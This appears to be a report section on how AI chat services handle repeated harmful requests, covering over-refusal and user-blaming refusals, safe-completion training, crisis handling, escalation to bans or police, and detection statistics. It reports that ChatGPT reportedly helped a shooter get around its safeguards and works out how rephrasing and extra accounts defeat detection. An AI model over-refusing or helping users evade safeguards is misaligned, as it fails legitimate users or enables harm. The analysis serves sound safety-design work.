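Private storage also makes mistakes harder to correct. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved problems. When OpenAI's system flags a customer, OpenAI's staff can't read the messages behind the flag. The customer has to investigate its own records and decide whether to share them. Unless it shares the messages, OpenAI can't check whether two linked requests had the same aim.

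## Decide how to reply and when to act

Linking a user's attempts helps only if the service acts on the link. It must choose a reply to the next request within seconds. It may also limit how fast the user can send requests, ask a person to review the chats, close the account or contact someone outside the service. The right step depends on how likely the suspicion is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do.

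Under one possible rule, *cumulative refusal*, a service counts earlier refused requests against later versions of the same request. If someone asks how much of a substance is dangerous and is refused, giving a new reason won't help, whether the person is a poisoner who invented it or a carer telling the truth. The service can reduce the harm to the carer by choosing a reply that suits everyone who might be asking. If it withholds the dangerous amount and gives the number of a poison helpline, the carer can get expert help within minutes and the poisoner learns nothing useful.

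### Withhold the detail and help with the rest

That reply is called a safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write them. The older model o3 had learned to respond according to the intent it inferred from the request, and it refused one wording of a technical question but answered another in full. Someone who keeps rewording a request is looking for a wording that gets the full answer. Safe-completion training focuses instead on whether the answer is safe, because a dangerous detail is equally dangerous however the user asked for it.

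The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable instructions, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. It then practises on many prompts, while other models score each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both between 0 and 1. The reward is

h × s

A clearly dangerous answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because h is low. A refusal with good alternatives might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. But a more detailed reply with a minor violation might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, for a higher reward of 0.72.

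On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two versions of one model that differed only in that training. Human reviewers rated 90% of replies from the safe-completion version as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The gain in helpfulness was clearer, with reviewers finding the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other reply in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

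These tests score each reply separately, so they don't cover the risk that partial answers add up over repeated requests. Suppose the study chatbot explains the history behind the exam but also reveals two of the twenty answers each time, chosen at random. After 20 requests, the student will have about 88% of the key. If the chatbot always reveals the same two answers, the student never gets more than two. The model therefore needs to withhold the same details every time, which random sampling makes harder.

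To measure this risk, a tester can give the judge all N replies to a request at once and ask whether together they contain the forbidden content. A service can do something similar with Magnet's checklist of what each user has obtained. A service can also withhold the answer entirely. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This leaves users less to combine, but a user with a good reason for asking also gets less.

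### Refuse without blaming the person

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals rated refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64, both close to the neutral 4. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Most of the examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mainly describe bad experiences, so the ratings may be too low.

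In the interviews, users described blunt refusals as shaming, but a gentle change of subject could be worse because it was harder to recognise as a refusal. One user preferred blunt refusals because they at least made clear that something she said had triggered the system. Some wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. One user switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and neither company could link that kind of retry to the first attempt.

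People can lie when they answer a clarifying question, so the chatbot should use the answer to choose what other help to offer, such as which helpline to suggest, but should still withhold the dangerous detail.

Current models often blame the user. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models justified 70% of their refusals by describing the request as harmful, illegal or wrong, and gave no reason in 23%. About 40% of refusals of prompts about suicide and self-harm criticised the request, although clinical guidance calls for a nonjudgmental attitude. That figure rests on few prompts, since the 200 covered 14 topics. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while models from early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer.

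People seem to prefer refusals that include an explanation. Li, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which users found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than refusals that informed or redirected them. In a 2025 study, users rated unexplained refusals below replies that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous part. That comparison varied both the explanation and the information, so users may have valued the information more.

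None of these studies measured whether an explanation leads to fewer further attempts. Kireyev's analysis of chat logs measured whether refusals make people leave, but not whether the wording of a refusal matters. An explanation could discourage further attempts or help them succeed. If the chatbot says that the user seems to want to hurt someone, an attacker knows what to change. If it instead says that it gives nobody this detail, whatever their reason, the attacker learns little and an honest user may see no point in asking again. A provider could test this by assigning refusal wordings at random and counting later attempts from the same accounts.

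### Keep talking to a person in crisis

Ending the conversation would prevent further attempts in it, but it could harm someone who is thinking about suicide. A clinician interviewed by Tang and colleagues warned that merely giving a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". Another clinician thought that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. The person may also open a new chat or another company's chatbot, which may have no record of the warning signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a frightened user with delusions. In it, ChatGPT suggests human help, then asks a question that keeps the person talking.

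The argument for ending the chat is that every further message could produce a dangerous answer, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty, which could still mean almost one failure in 20. The clinicians also doubted that a chatbot can judge someone's mood, and generally favoured referral to a human. But some users couldn't easily reach professional care, and one feared that calling a crisis line would lead to a police visit.

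A service can stop answering the dangerous request without ending the conversation. One user proposed a "listening mode", in which people could keep writing but the chatbot would stop responding in its usual voice. The service could also apply a stricter filter for the rest of the chat. If that cut the chance of a dangerous answer from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, 20 more attempts would carry a 2% risk instead of 18%. ChatGPT already sends parts of conversations that show acute distress to models chosen to handle them better, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

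Referral can also be part of the conversation. One clinician suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use, because making a choice reminds people that they still have some control. These proposals come from interviews, and the researchers didn't test whether they lead more people to get help.

Ending a chat does less harm to a would-be attacker than to a person in crisis, but it removes any chance to calm the attacker down and doesn't stop them from starting a new chat. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats that show a fixation on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

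### Move up a ladder of responses

A service can take stronger steps as the evidence grows. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes many of the steps for ChatGPT, and its other publications add the rest:

| Step | Self-harm | Threats to others | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful replies | Withhold instructions and offer crisis resources | Withhold usable detail, with stricter limits after warning signs | A less helpful answer |
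| Friction | Suggest breaks in very long sessions | End the chat (planned) | Delay or a lost conversation |
| Human review | Trained staff check serious concerns | Trained staff assess the flagged activity in context | A stranger reads private messages |
| Alert to someone close | A parent, or a contact whom an adult has chosen | None described | Embarrassment or conflict at home |
| Suspension | Not described as a response to distress | Ban the user's accounts and try to block new ones | Loss of the service |
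| Police | Not referred, under the policy of August 2025 | Referred if the risk is imminent and credible | A police investigation |

A rate limit, another form of friction, delays a user's eventual success but doesn't prevent it. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the service allows five refused attempts a day, the chance of success is 5% on the first day and 60% after 18 days. That delay may protect someone whose crisis passes within hours, but it does little to stop a poisoner who is willing to wait.

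The alert to a chosen person is called Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began offering to adults in May 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that when an automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and the contact gets only a brief message.

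OpenAI aims to complete these reviews within an hour, according to mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions*. A user can make dozens of attempts in that time, so the service still needs an automatic block. Trusted Contact protects only people who set it up beforehand.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its 2026 policy likewise mentions police only for harm to others. OpenAI's October 2025 document allows sharing the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect teenagers.

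### When a ban was not enough

OpenAI's system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the company's role in a letter to Canada's AI minister and disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

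The detector and reviewers found the right person, but the ban didn't keep that person off the service. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer such an account to the police, because its new criteria don't require the user to discuss a target, means and timing in the chat. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes reporting that ChatGPT had also helped the shooter get around its safeguards.

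British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to report the activity, according to Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, as paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. The dispute may delay any independent account of what the reviewers saw.

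Another case shows referral working. OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man in Florida to the FBI after he described plans to kill his former girlfriend. The police arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on *USA Today*. The police also had threatening messages he had sent to the woman, so the chats weren't the only evidence.

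Neither case can show where the threshold for calling the police should be, since that would require knowing how many people wrote similar things and harmed nobody. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged over the past year. The results would at least show how many more people OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria.

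### What stopping a user achieves

The value of stopping someone can be calculated from two numbers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and the service detects each failed attempt with chance d and stops the user at the first detection. Every attempt then has one of three outcomes:

- The user succeeds, with chance p.
- The attempt fails and the service detects it, with chance (1 − p) × d.
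- The attempt fails and the service misses it, with chance (1 − p) × (1 − d). Nothing has changed, and the user can try again.

Only success or detection ends the sequence. If the user never gives up, the chance that it ends in success is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a p = 0.01 chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a d = 0.1 chance of being detected, the chance that the user succeeds before being detected is 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9%. Without detection, the same user would eventually succeed, so a detector that misses nine out of ten failed attempts still prevents most successes. On average, the sequence ends after about nine attempts.

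If the service stops the user only at the third detection, the user has to lose this race three times. The chance of losing once is about 91%, so the chance of losing three times is 0.91³, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of success. New accounts have the same effect:

| Rule | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first detection | 9% |
| Stop at the third detection | 25% |
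| Stop at the first detection, but the user opens ten accounts | 62% |
| Stop at the third detection, and the user opens ten accounts | 94% |

One reason to wait until the third detection is to protect harmless users. Suppose someone asks a harmless question in five versions, and the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one. Stopping users at the first detection would stop almost 10% of such people, while stopping them at the third would stop fewer than one in 10,000.

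These figures assume that attempts are independent and that p and d never change, but real users break both assumptions. A carer's question may look dangerous however it is worded, and then three detections are hardly stronger evidence than one. An attacker may learn from each failure, which raises p and lowers d.

Differences between users matter even more. If the service detects 20% of failed attempts by half its attackers and none by the other half, the average d is still 0.1. But the undetectable half always succeed eventually, so the overall success rate is 52% instead of 9%. A tester should therefore measure d separately for each way of asking, to find any where it is close to zero.

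### How often a flag is right

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, 100 would be harmful, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags (90 of 1,090) would be correct.

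OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements by comparing them to tests for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The next table shows what would help most:

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catch every harmful conversation | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
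| Add reviewers who confirm 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones | 81 | 50 | 62% |

The reviewers' accuracy in the last row is invented, and real reviewers may do worse. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Judging a reply differs from judging how dangerous a user is, but both depend on incomplete information.

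An automatic flag with an 8% chance of being right can justify action. There are about 11 false flags for every correct one, so a step is worthwhile if its benefit in a correct case is more than 11 times its harm in a false one. Offering a crisis line or withholding a dangerous detail could easily meet that standard. Human review may meet it too, if few people see the messages. Suspending the account would punish about 11 harmless people for each harmful one, and calling the police would be worse. Even after the review in the table, 38% of the remaining flags are wrong, so a police referral needs further evidence, such as a named target or a plan.

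A larger share of flags is correct when the behaviour is more common. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 15 in 10,000, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector with the same accuracy were applied once a week to each user, about 57% of its flags would be correct. This supports offering help widely to people who may be suicidal.

Repeated attempts can also make a flag more reliable. If one in 100 of the people who repeat a refused request five times is dangerous, 90% of the same detector's flags in that group would be right. But the harmless people in the group include testers, novelists and carers whose questions resemble an attacker's. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 0.1%, only 15% of its flags would be right. A service therefore can't assume that its false-positive rate for ordinary traffic also holds for people who keep asking.

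### Privacy and over-refusal

Stronger monitoring means a company reads more of what people write in private. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that a lower threshold for calling the police would encourage surveillance and could expose innocent users to investigation. The duty to report might then extend to email and stored documents. Reporting could also make people in crisis say less. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that clients often feel betrayed when she reports a suicide risk, and vow to tell her nothing more. A therapist may repair that relationship, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

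One reply to the privacy objection is that companies already monitor chats and decide what to report, so the choice is partly about who sets the rules. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots wouldn't settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour. Geist wants companies to publish their standards and report their referrals every year. This wouldn't prevent a wrong decision, but outsiders could check the rules before another tragedy. The base-rate calculation supports caution about involving the police and shows why low-impact steps need much less certainty.

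The other objection is that a suspicious service will refuse too many harmless people. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more conservatively after warning signs in recent chats. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that it also announced limits on detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Such a rule helps against rephrasing because users gain nothing by inventing a reason. But it also denies that detail to historians, and Bot Mutiny notes that the limits cover information available elsewhere online, so they may do little to hinder a determined attacker.

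Safe completions reduce this harm because the historian still gets a general answer. OpenAI offers appeals, which can correct wrongful bans. But a user who gets a vaguer answer may never know that an earlier chat caused it, and so has no reason to appeal. Services could reduce that harm by letting a warning expire after a set time and telling users when it has affected a reply, although telling them would also inform attackers.

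Too little data has been published to judge either objection. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It had reported more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier, which would make the rate roughly one referral for every four million users. That rate could reflect careful restraint or many missed threats. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027. To be useful, they would have to include the number of flags, the share that reviewers confirmed, the number of bans overturned on appeal, and the number of referrals that police found justified.
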